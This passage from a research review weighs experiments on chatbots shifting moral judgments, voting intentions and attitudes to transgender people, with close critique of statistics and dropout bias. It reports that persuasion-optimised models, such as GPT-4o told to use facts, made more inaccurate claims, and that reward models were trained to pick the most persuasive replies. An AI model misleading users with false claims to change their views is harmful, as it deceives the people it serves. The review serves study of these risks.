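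Teng and colleagues tried to address this by splitting the neutral-chat ratings into high and low ones. Right after the conversations, ratings had moved more when the chatbot had argued for a change, although the evidence for leniency was weak (p = 0.045). By the follow-up two weeks later, the high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen too. Teng and colleagues see this as evidence of a lasting effect, because the ratings the chatbot had lowered held steady over the same period. But if the neutral-chat ratings fell towards them, the gap the chatbot had created was shrinking. They don't compare the first and last ratings for these split groups, so it is unclear how much of the gap remained.

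The immediate change could also have come from people thinking harder about the act. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so a balanced discussion that reminded people of things they had overlooked might have produced the same pattern. Comparing the results with those from a chat about cats can't rule this out. The experiment also didn't test whether a chatbot can make a harsh judgment harsher, which is what might happen to a parent who already disapproves of a gay child.

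The claim that the effect strengthened rests on Cohen's d, which the paper reports as rising from 0.735 to 1.038 for leniency and from 1.576 to 2.269 for strictness. The paper's p-values suggest that these numbers are instead the standard deviations of the changes in rating. Cohen's d should have been calculated by dividing the average changes by these standard deviations, which gives values that fall from about 0.54 to 0.51 for leniency and from about 0.79 to 0.65 for strictness. The effect would still be moderate, but it would not have strengthened.

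Teng and colleagues' removal of outliers adds some uncertainty to their follow-up result. In an analysis that combined both directions, they excluded two people whose results were more than two standard deviations from the average, a rule that would exclude someone from most samples of this size. The follow-up result was then only just significant (p = 0.043), and they don't report it with those two people included. The combined measure also counted any drift towards the middle as successful persuasion in the chatbot's conversations but not in the neutral ones.

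Teng and colleagues didn't ask participants directly whether they had noticed an attempt to influence them. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but this is weak evidence that they didn't notice. A person can like someone they know is trying to change their mind, and can find a chatbot convincing when it talks about cats. Krügel and colleagues provide better evidence of unnoticed influence, because they asked people what they would have judged without advice.

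### Wrong, but not punishable

The chatbot had a less consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted. When Teng and colleagues combined the results for arguments in favor of strictness and leniency, they found a small shift right after the conversation but none they could detect two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, the average punishment rating rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, but only the later rise was statistically significant. Arguments for leniency had no clear effect. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real change, and the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, not punishment.

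The difference between moral disapproval and wanting punishment matters because people can think an act is wrong without wanting anyone to suffer for it. Someone may believe that sex between men is a sin and also believe that the state should not punish it, that an employer should not sack a gay man, and that his family should still invite him to dinner. Someone else may see the sin as a reason to punish, sack and exclude him. If a chatbot made both people disapprove slightly more, it might change how only one of them treats a gay relative. Wanting punishment is closer to discrimination than moral disapproval is, but people who want it don't necessarily act on it.

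### Models' own moral advice

Teng and colleagues told their chatbot which way to influence users, but chatbots can also have moral leanings without being instructed to. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with people on realistic dilemmas and found that the models more often favoured doing nothing. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an example from 404 Media, a user is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias would answer "no" whether the user asked if they should leave the call to help or if they should stay on it.

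The biases appeared in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 post-trained for use as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training. According to Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025), Maier said the team had not examined how users react to such advice.

A bias of this kind could affect a family even without hostility toward anyone. Suppose one father asks whether he should let his son bring a boyfriend to dinner, and another asks whether he should stop his son from doing so. A model that answers no to both is advising the first father to keep the boyfriend away and the second to let him come. Gemini's advice that Maureen should not object to the school's rule is consistent with a preference for inaction, but one answer can't show that this preference was the cause.

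Newer tests show that the biases vary a lot between models. In Lee, Song and colleagues' *OMIT the Action* (2026), eight models answered 218 pairs of questions, such as whether to have a friend put down a badly injured deer and whether to stop a friend who is about to do it. Individual models chose inaction both times in 6% to 55% of pairs. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. The average was 30% for these unusually contested dilemmas, compared with 17% for a random selection from the wider pool.

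*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten more recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The largest yes-no biases came from the words "yes" and "no" themselves or from the order of the options, and had little to do with the models' moral positions. Some of the newest models had a hidden preference for the affirmative option instead. When Huang let the models answer in their own words, their decisions largely agreed with the ratings they gave on a graded scale. People usually ask chatbots for more than a yes or no, so this bias probably matters less in ordinary conversation than in tests.

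### From nepotism to LGBTQ+ people

Teng and colleagues chose their eight scenarios because people in a pilot study had rated them near the middle of the scale, so ratings could move either way. Many people's moral views of gay and transgender people are far from the middle. These views may come from scripture or from loving someone who is gay, and changing them could mean falling out with a congregation or a family, which is rarely a risk when people change their minds about nepotism. The conflicting results on the bridge problem also leave it unclear how well a chatbot's advice works against strong feelings.

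The scenarios also concern single acts. Judging the manager more harshly gives a person no reason to think worse of managers in general, whereas someone who comes to see gay relationships as wrong may think worse of every gay couple they know. Teng and colleagues' closest scenario to sexual morality involves a very drunk woman kissing several strangers on a bus, and they report only averages across scenarios. The size of the shifts in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how far a chatbot could move moral views of LGBTQ+ people.

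The findings probably apply best to people who are unsure. Ikeda found that people who worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to change their answers after advice, while their trust in AI made no detectable difference. A parent whose child has just come out may never have had to decide what they think, and may badly want to be told. They could plausibly adopt a chatbot's view without being given a good argument and later remember it as their own, whether or not the chatbot encouraged them to accept the child.

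## What makes a chatbot conversation persuasive

In the trolley experiments, ChatGPT's recommendation was as persuasive without an argument as with one. Experiments on political opinions mostly suggest that arguments do make a difference. Chatbots have changed these opinions most when they made a lot of factual claims, whether or not the claims were true.

The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its instructions, its training and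 the information it had about the user, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

Their results show how far people moved on average on a 100-point scale, not how much the share of people who support a policy changed. In the earlier immigration experiment, for example, the share of supporters rose by 13 percentage points, but people moved only about 9 points out of 100 on average.

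### Dialogue

Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did, which the researchers report as gains of 41% and 52%. The first percentage doesn't match the published points, which give 48%, but the gain is large either way. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

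*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for dialogue over single messages. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's existing views on immigration or on the place of teachers' social and political views in the classroom. People outside the control groups got a generic message, a message tailored to them, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the chatbot encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. Attitudes typically moved by 2.5 to 4 points. The six-turn argument did about as well as the generic message, and the interview was often the weakest of the four.

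The two studies may disagree because their conversations gave people different amounts of new information. Argyle and colleagues' conversations lasted a few minutes at most. A model's summaries of the main argument each person received overlapped strongly across the four groups, so people who chatted received little that they would not have read in the message. The interview gave participants no new information. Hackenburg and colleagues' nine-minute conversations could include much more information than a 200-word message.

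A later experiment supports this explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and found that the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. They then made the AI reply about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, which cut its average message from 294 words to 55. The AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had by then practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to about 12. The conversations had as many turns as before, so taking turns was not enough to give the AI its advantage. Because length and speed changed together, it is unclear how much each mattered.

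Comparisons across studies also suggest that conversations are more persuasive than single messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the difference at about half a standard deviation, after allowing for the model and the topic. However, studies that use conversations may differ from the others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that compares the two directly.

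Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also followed up with people five to ten months after a single conversation. Most of the AI's effect had disappeared by then, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Factual claims

In the *Science* study, the researchers gave the chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. The basic version told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the user's own moral values, or try deep canvassing, a non-judgmental style of conversation that uses personal stories and perspective-taking to reduce prejudice. The most persuasive version, which told the model to use facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic version. The moral-values and deep-canvassing versions were less persuasive than the basic one.

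Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested. This is strong evidence that making more claims increases persuasion, but the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A chatbot told to use evidence may also sound more confident or better organised, which could explain some of the effect.

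Facts may do less to make people act than to change their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), telling the chatbot to use information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign a petition.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). According to *Artificial intelligence*, a Nature Asia press release (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their countries' 2025 elections.

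Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved voters who initially favoured the other candidate by about 10 points.

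Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect in the American experiment remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed a candidate's policies than when they discussed personality. They were far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

The American participants had volunteered for a study and knew that the AI would try to persuade them. People who use chatbots for other things may rarely have such a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation moved views about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion.

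### When asking for facts backfired

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four newer models with a campaign video of a human advocate. In the first experiment, run in August 2025 with 12,988 participants, conversations with the chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 points, while the video raised it by 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8). In the earlier immigration experiment, which used an older version of Claude, the chatbot and the video were equally persuasive.

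Newer models are probably more persuasive, but they also had more time in this comparison. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns. In a parallel test, chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so the researchers used an estimate of 5.9 points from their previous study.

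Half of the chatbots were told to use facts, the same instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study. This time the instruction made no clear difference overall, and it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

| Model | Basic instructions | Instructions to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

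The figures are percentage points, averaged over the two issues. Each has a standard error of just over one point, so the three small gains could easily be due to chance. The drop for GPT-4.1 is harder to attribute to chance, especially as GPT-5 had an even larger drop in the second experiment. Claude and Grok gained again in that experiment.

To find out why, Chen, Kalla and Le used a model to rate 4,790 conversations from the second experiment on ten persuasive strategies. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as phoning a state representative, and less in those where it rebutted the user. Citing sources and numbers made almost no difference. With basic instructions, GPT-5 suggested actions unusually often. Telling the models to concentrate on facts may therefore have made GPT-5 less persuasive by displacing these suggestions, with less effect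 on Claude and Grok, which made fewer of them.

This explanation is plausible, but the ratings can't establish it. A chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the user has started to agree, and more likely to rebut a user who keeps objecting. The suggestions could therefore result from persuasion, and the rebuttals from its failure. Chen, Kalla and Le warn against treating the associations as causal. They also question the evidence from the election experiments, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally.

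Together, the studies still suggest that claims matter. The debating experiments included newer models than these, and the number of claims again predicted persuasion closely. But asking for more facts doesn't seem to make every model more persuasive.

### Training and model size

A developer can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods in the *Science* study. In the first, they trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no detectable difference to how persuasive the models were. In the second, they used about 56,000 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the one it rated most persuasive. This worked well for openly available models but helped commercial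 ones much less.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to use facts | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, openly available models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Tailoring to the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Imitation may work in other circumstances. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that training on persuasive data made a misaligned model more persuasive (d = 0.30), and that further training on preferences did not increase the effect. The researchers did not register their analysis plan in advance, so this result needs to be replicated.

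Bigger models were more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues gave them all the same conversational training. Among commercial models, which companies train in different ways, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although those two models are probably much larger. It also moved opinions about 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, which the researchers attribute to post-training.

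Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A campaign group with a modest budget might therefore not need the most advanced model to argue persuasively for or against LGBTQ+ rights. However, the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system was larger than the Llama model alone.

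### Tailoring to the user

Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to a particular person has made little difference in experiments, though many people worry about it. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party. This tailoring increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from a tailored message, in experiments that could reliably have detected a difference of about two points.

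Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Their 900 participants each had a ten-minute online debate with a person or with GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with the information would be more persuasive than a human without it about 64% of the time. GPT-4 without the information was not detectably more persuasive than a human, and having it did not make humans more persuasive.

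The 81% doesn't contradict the gain of 0.4 points, because it compares tailored GPT-4 with people. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal information isolates the effect of tailoring, and that difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), with about 150 debates in each group. Small studies that reach significance often overstate an effect.

The debate format could explain some of the remaining difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and they suspect that the personal information helped it choose which issues to raise. Choosing well matters more when a chatbot can make only a few points, since one that makes 20 will probably include the best one anyway.

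Participants also had to defend a side the researchers assigned them. In every group except the one that faced tailored GPT-4, they tended to become more attached to that side. Tailoring may therefore have worked partly by preventing this increase in attachment. Argyle and colleagues' participants didn't have to defend an assigned side, so tailoring had less of this effect to prevent.

Other experiments suggest that tailoring does not reliably make a chatbot more persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, note that Lin and colleagues' first three experiments seemed to show a benefit, but a fourth, which included untailored conversations for comparison, found no significant difference. In their own experiment, 407 people judged a fictional flood-defence budget. A chatbot that explained its points through participants' jobs or hobbies was less persuasive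 than a plain one unless it was also warm. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored donation appeals did better than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

The small gain in the *Science* study is the best estimate for an ordinary chatbot that can write at length. Tailoring an argument is also different from changing the answer, as Bard did when users said they were religious. A chatbot that has little success tailoring an argument to a Muslim user could still influence that user by taking a different position.

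### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive settings in the *Science* study also produced more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using a model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but about 13 percentage points less accurate.

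The researchers estimated the effect of choosing the most persuasive option for every setting. Opinions would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Each conversation would contain about 22 claims, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up.

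If Rand is right, falsehoods are a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. In one test that supports him, the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. But the test was weak because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

The debating experiments provide better evidence that false claims neither help nor hurt persuasion much. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think the other side had made things up. Someone in Maureen's position could read a dozen confident statements about school rules and trans children without noticing which were wrong.

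In all three countries where Lin and colleagues ran experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Those claims were about candidates and their policies, so they don't show whether chatbots' arguments about LGBTQ+ people have a similar imbalance.

### Religion, disgust and identity

These experiments mostly concerned policies and candidates, so applying their results to feelings about gay or transgender people involves some guesswork. Disagreement alone doesn't seem to prevent persuasion. In the *Science* study, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved toward its position by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all participants, partly because they started further from that position.

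Firmly settled views may be harder to shift. American voters, who had known Trump for years, moved by only a few points. Vargiu and Nai report that a similar chatbot had a double-digit effect on views of a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. But the Canadian and Polish results show that large shifts are possible even in national elections. Salvi and colleagues found no significant advantage for tailored GPT-4 on the topics where opinions were strongest, but the estimated advantage was still large, and the sample was too small to show that these opinions were more resistant.

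Factual claims should work best on the parts of an attitude that depend on facts. A father who thinks his parenting made his son gay might change his mind when a chatbot describes the research. If he thinks sex between men is a sin because scripture forbids it, research on what makes people gay doesn't address his reason. A chatbot could still tell him how scholars have interpreted the relevant passages, which could move him in either direction. A chatbot has less to argue against when an attitude comes from disgust, although the bridge experiments had conflicting results on whether advice can overcome revulsion.

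Tailoring might also matter more for religion than the averages suggest. Yazan and colleagues cite the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who argue that tailoring to a characteristic should work only if the person cares about it. People are more likely to care deeply about their faith than about their age group, so a chatbot that argued from within a user's own religious tradition might be unusually persuasive. In the *Science* study, however, chatbots told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given basic instructions. A chatbot that wrongly assumed what a Christian or Muslim user believed could also easily put them off.

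Changing someone's opinion of a policy may not change their view of the people involved. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether those who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. On immigration, people moved towards the other side's position without gaining respect for its supporters. Respect rose only after conversations about teaching, where the chatbot often argued directly for tolerance. A voter could similarly come to support transgender people's access to restrooms without feeling warmer towards them, or come to oppose it without feeling hostile. Deep canvassing did poorly in the *Science* study, but the study measured opinions on political issues, and canvassers developed the method to reduce prejudice.

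## Experiments on attitudes to transgender people and other minorities

The best evidence that deep canvassing reduces prejudice comes from conversations between people. In Miami in 2015, volunteers talked to voters on their doorsteps about transgender people, and Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that the voters were still more accepting three months later. Researchers have since given chatbots scripts and instructions modelled on deep canvassing. These chatbots have also made people more accepting, but the effect is usually smaller, and it is less clear that it lasts.

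### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Broockman and Kalla set out to build on a 2014 paper which reported that canvassers had lastingly changed voters' minds about same-sex marriage. According to Scientific American's *How to Shift Anti-Transgender Attitudes*, they found irregularities in the paper while preparing their own study. Michael LaCour had fabricated much of the data, and his co-author, Donald Green, retracted the paper. Broockman and Kalla still thought the canvassing method had promise, so they tested it themselves.

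Miami-Dade County had recently banned discrimination against transgender people, and the two LGBT organisations that ran the canvass feared a backlash. Their canvassers told voters that they might have to vote on the law, asked for their views, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked about a time when other people had judged the voter for being different, and encouraged the voter to see a parallel with transgender people's experiences. The conversations lasted about ten minutes.

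Broockman and Kalla recruited participants by writing to 68,378 registered voters, 1,825 of whom completed an online survey. They randomly assigned about half of these respondents to this conversation and half to one about recycling. The researchers compared only the 501 people who came to the door, so both groups consisted of people who open the door to a stranger, who may differ from those who don't. The follow-up surveys looked like part of a general university poll, with dozens of unrelated questions, so voters had little reason to give the answers they thought the canvassers wanted.

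Voters who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 degrees higher on the feeling thermometer than voters who had talked about recycling. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 degrees between 1998 and 2012. The first group was more accepting in all four follow-up surveys, and 385 people completed the last one, after three months. The conversations made both Democrats and Republicans more accepting, and both transgender and non-transgender canvassers were effective.

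The evidence on the anti-discrimination law is weaker. The two groups supported it equally in the first two follow-ups. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they defined it in the third survey. In that survey, the canvassed voters were 0.36 points more supportive than the recycling group on a scale from −3 to +3. All the voters then watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained, at 0.40 points, and was 0.30 points at three months. These last two gaps were significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in one direction and is easier to pass.

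Experiments like this are rare. Paluck's (2016) commentary on the study noted that only about 11% of studies on reducing prejudice had tested the effect of a real-world intervention. Broockman cautioned in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Opportunity & Access* that a similar study on abortion had found no effect. Pacific Standard's *A Chat on the Porch Reduces Transphobia* quotes a warning from him and Kalla that attitudes to transgender people may be less entrenched than some other prejudices. These attitudes may be more entrenched now than in 2015, when some voters apparently didn't know the word "transgender", so even human canvassers might struggle to produce a 10-degree change today.

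### Six exchanges with GPT-4o

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, gave a chatbot a similar task. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 2,877 US adults from an online panel to two groups. Everyone first answered questions about their moral values and their feelings towards transgender people. One group (1,430) then had a conversation of about six exchanges with GPT-4o, while the other (1,447) went straight to the final questions.

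The system prompt instructed GPT-4o to act as an expert persuader, look for common ground and avoid arguments. It also instructed the chatbot to match its case for transgender rights to the person's moral values, as measured by a standard questionnaire on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For example, the chatbot might talk about unequal legal protection with someone who valued fairness, and about medical organisations' guidelines with someone who valued authority.

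The table shows the estimated effects after Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and for who dropped out. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly what the true effect could plausibly be.

| Measure | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0–100) | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Agreement with statements supporting their rights | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
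| Willingness to act in support of them | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

The immediate rise in warmth was less than half the rise the Miami canvassers achieved. The paper's standard errors imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about 31 degrees, so the effect was small (d = 0.13). Crabtree and colleagues describe the effects in the other two rows as standard deviations, but judging by the standard errors, they are probably points on the original answer scales. If so, the immediate effects were about 0.08 standard deviations for agreement and 0.18 for willingness to act.

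A week later, none of the adjusted effects was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. The estimate for agreement was the same as before, but it was no longer significant because only 1,155 of the 2,681 people who had finished the first survey returned. The effects on warmth and willingness to act seem more likely to have weakened, because their estimates fell.

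The brief rise in willingness to act is hard to interpret. Crabtree and colleagues asked people how likely they were to sign a petition, share information on social media, or discuss transgender rights with friends or family. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to end by suggesting action. In an example conversation, it suggests contacting lawmakers and the participant agrees. People who have just agreed to something may say they are likely to do it and then forget. The researchers did not ask participants how they would treat a transgender colleague, tenant or relative.

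### Did the arguments make the difference?

Crabtree and colleagues had some people talk to GPT-4o and others have no conversation. They wanted to know how a persuasive chatbot compares with doing nothing, which is a reasonable question for a campaign group. But their experiment can't show whether people warmed to transgender people because of the chatbot's arguments or because they had just spent several minutes talking to something friendly.

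An experiment on political opponents suggests that chatting with a chatbot does little by itself to improve attitudes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 679 Democrats to three groups. One group spent ten minutes talking about the environment with a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Another debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, and the third played Space Invaders. The first group rated Republicans 29.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 17.0 in the group that discussed pets and 17.1 in the group that played the game.

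Friendly conversation is therefore unlikely to explain all of Crabtree and colleagues' result. But their participants could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because the questions about transgender people came straight after a chatbot had argued for transgender rights. The Miami surveys largely avoided this problem.

It is also unclear whether matching people's values helped. Crabtree and colleagues say in the published abstract that their analyses support the idea that matching "played a key role", but the chatbot often failed to match participants' values. It emphasised fairness most in about nine out of ten conversations, even though participants' values varied much more. It concentrated on both of a person's top two values in 36% of conversations, on only one of them in 48%, and on neither in 16%.

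People whose top two values the chatbot matched ended up about 4.8 degrees warmer than people for whom it matched neither, after adjustment for their initial feelings and several other differences. This suggests that matching may help, but the researchers did not randomise it. Participants who engaged more with the conversation may have revealed more about their values, for example, and also been easier to persuade. Crabtree and colleagues tried to adjust for engagement, but they can't rule out explanations like this, and they found no benefit from matching a week later. The experiments on political persuasion, several of which randomised tailoring, give little reason to expect a large benefit from it.

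People who put more weight on purity, loyalty or authority moved less towards agreeing with the statements about rights. This analysis was exploratory, but the result fits the suggestion that moral views rooted in religion or disgust are harder for a chatbot to change.

### How dropout can create an effect

The lack of a comparison conversation also made dropout more uneven between the groups. In Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, 12.2% of the chatbot group left before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the other group, who had much less to do. If the people who left were less accepting than those who stayed, the chatbot would look more persuasive than it was.

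Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the study in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* on Facebook Messenger in spring 2023 and collected more than 5,000 survey responses, according to the University of Chicago's *Response Adaptive Experiments*. Their chatbot detected what a user was talking about and sent a relevant message written in advance, such as information or a story about someone else's experience. The researchers based these messages on scripts from the original canvassing study.

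Offer-Westort and colleagues found positive, statistically significant effects after adjusting for participants' characteristics and for dropout. But when they calculated how much dropout could have biased the results, the range of possible effects included zero.

Suppose a chatbot group and a control group have 100 people each. In both groups, 50 people rate transgender people at 80 on the feeling thermometer and 50 rate them at 20, so both averages are 50. The chatbot changes nobody's mind, but 12 of the colder people dislike the conversation and quit. Everyone in the control group finishes. The researchers then see these averages:

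Chatbot group: (50 × 80 + 38 × 20) ÷ 88 = 54.1

Control group: (50 × 80 + 50 × 20) ÷ 100 = 50.0

The chatbot appears to have made people's feelings 4.1 degrees warmer, about the same effect as GPT-4o had in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment, although nobody changed their mind.

To see how much dropout could matter, the researchers can remove 12 people from the control group too. If they remove the 12 coldest, the control average also becomes 54.1 and the effect disappears. If they remove the 12 warmest, the control average falls to 45.9 and the effect doubles to 8.2. The bounds on the effect are therefore 0 and 8.2, and because they include 0, the researchers can't conclude from them that the chatbot had any effect.

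Crabtree and colleagues used a version of this method, known as Lee bounds. The lower bound was −2.0 degrees for warmth and −0.14 for agreement with the statements about rights. Only willingness to act had a lower bound above zero (0.07), and a week later that bound was no longer above zero.

Bounds like these describe the worst case, and the truth is probably better. Crabtree and colleagues had asked everyone about their feelings beforehand, so they could compare people who started with similar feelings. In the invented example, this would show that nobody's feelings had changed. After such adjustments, their estimate for warmth only fell from 5.2 to about 4 degrees, which is good evidence that dropout does not explain the whole effect.

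But earlier answers can't show how the conversation affected the people who quit. Suppose 88 people each warm by 3 degrees and stay, while another 12 get annoyed, cool by 22 degrees each and leave. The gains and losses cancel out (264 degrees each), but the researchers see only the gains. Lee bounds don't solve this either, because they estimate the effect on people who would have stayed whichever group they were in. Nobody knows whether the people who left Crabtree and colleagues' experiment were annoyed, bored or short of time.

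### A chatbot against a one-minute video

Chen and colleagues' second study had much less dropout, and it compared the chatbot with video, which campaigns already use. In March 2025, they randomly assigned 5,267 people to discuss one of three policies with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watch a campaign video about one of them, or watch an unrelated video. They based the chatbot's instructions on training materials from earlier canvassing experiments, including the one in Miami, which Kalla also worked on. Participants typically wrote about 90 words over four turns.

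The table shows how much each treatment raised the share of people who supported its position, in percentage points.

| Position | Chatbot | Video |
|---|---|---|
| For transgender people's access to restrooms matching the gender they live every day | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| For lower college fees for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | 12.5 | 9.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots are about as persuasive as campaign videos. This is fair for the three policies combined, but the chatbot did clearly worse than the video on restroom access. It moved average opinion on that issue by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, while the video moved it by 0.35, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Measured in percentage points, the chatbot's effect on restroom access was also less than a third of its effect on college fees.

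The video may have had an advantage because it showed a real person, whereas the chatbot could only write about other people. Americans had also heard a lot about transgender people and restrooms by 2025, and may have known less about college fees for undocumented immigrants. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

The chatbot raised support by 7.1 points even among participants who had opposed restroom access beforehand, compared with 9.3 points for the video. Dropout is not a serious worry, because only 2.9% of people left the conversation about restrooms without answering the final question, compared with 0.1% of those who watched the unrelated video. Even if everyone who left was an opponent, and about half of the participants were supporters, this would have added only about 1.5 points to the effect.

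Chen and colleagues did not follow up with these participants, so their first study, on immigration, is the best guide to how long such effects last. According to an appendix, talking to the chatbot raised support for lower college fees by 15.5 points, of which 6.9 remained five weeks later. (The main text gives about 13 and 5.) The effect of the teacher's video faded about as fast, from 15.7 points to 7.0, so the fading isn't specific to chatbots.

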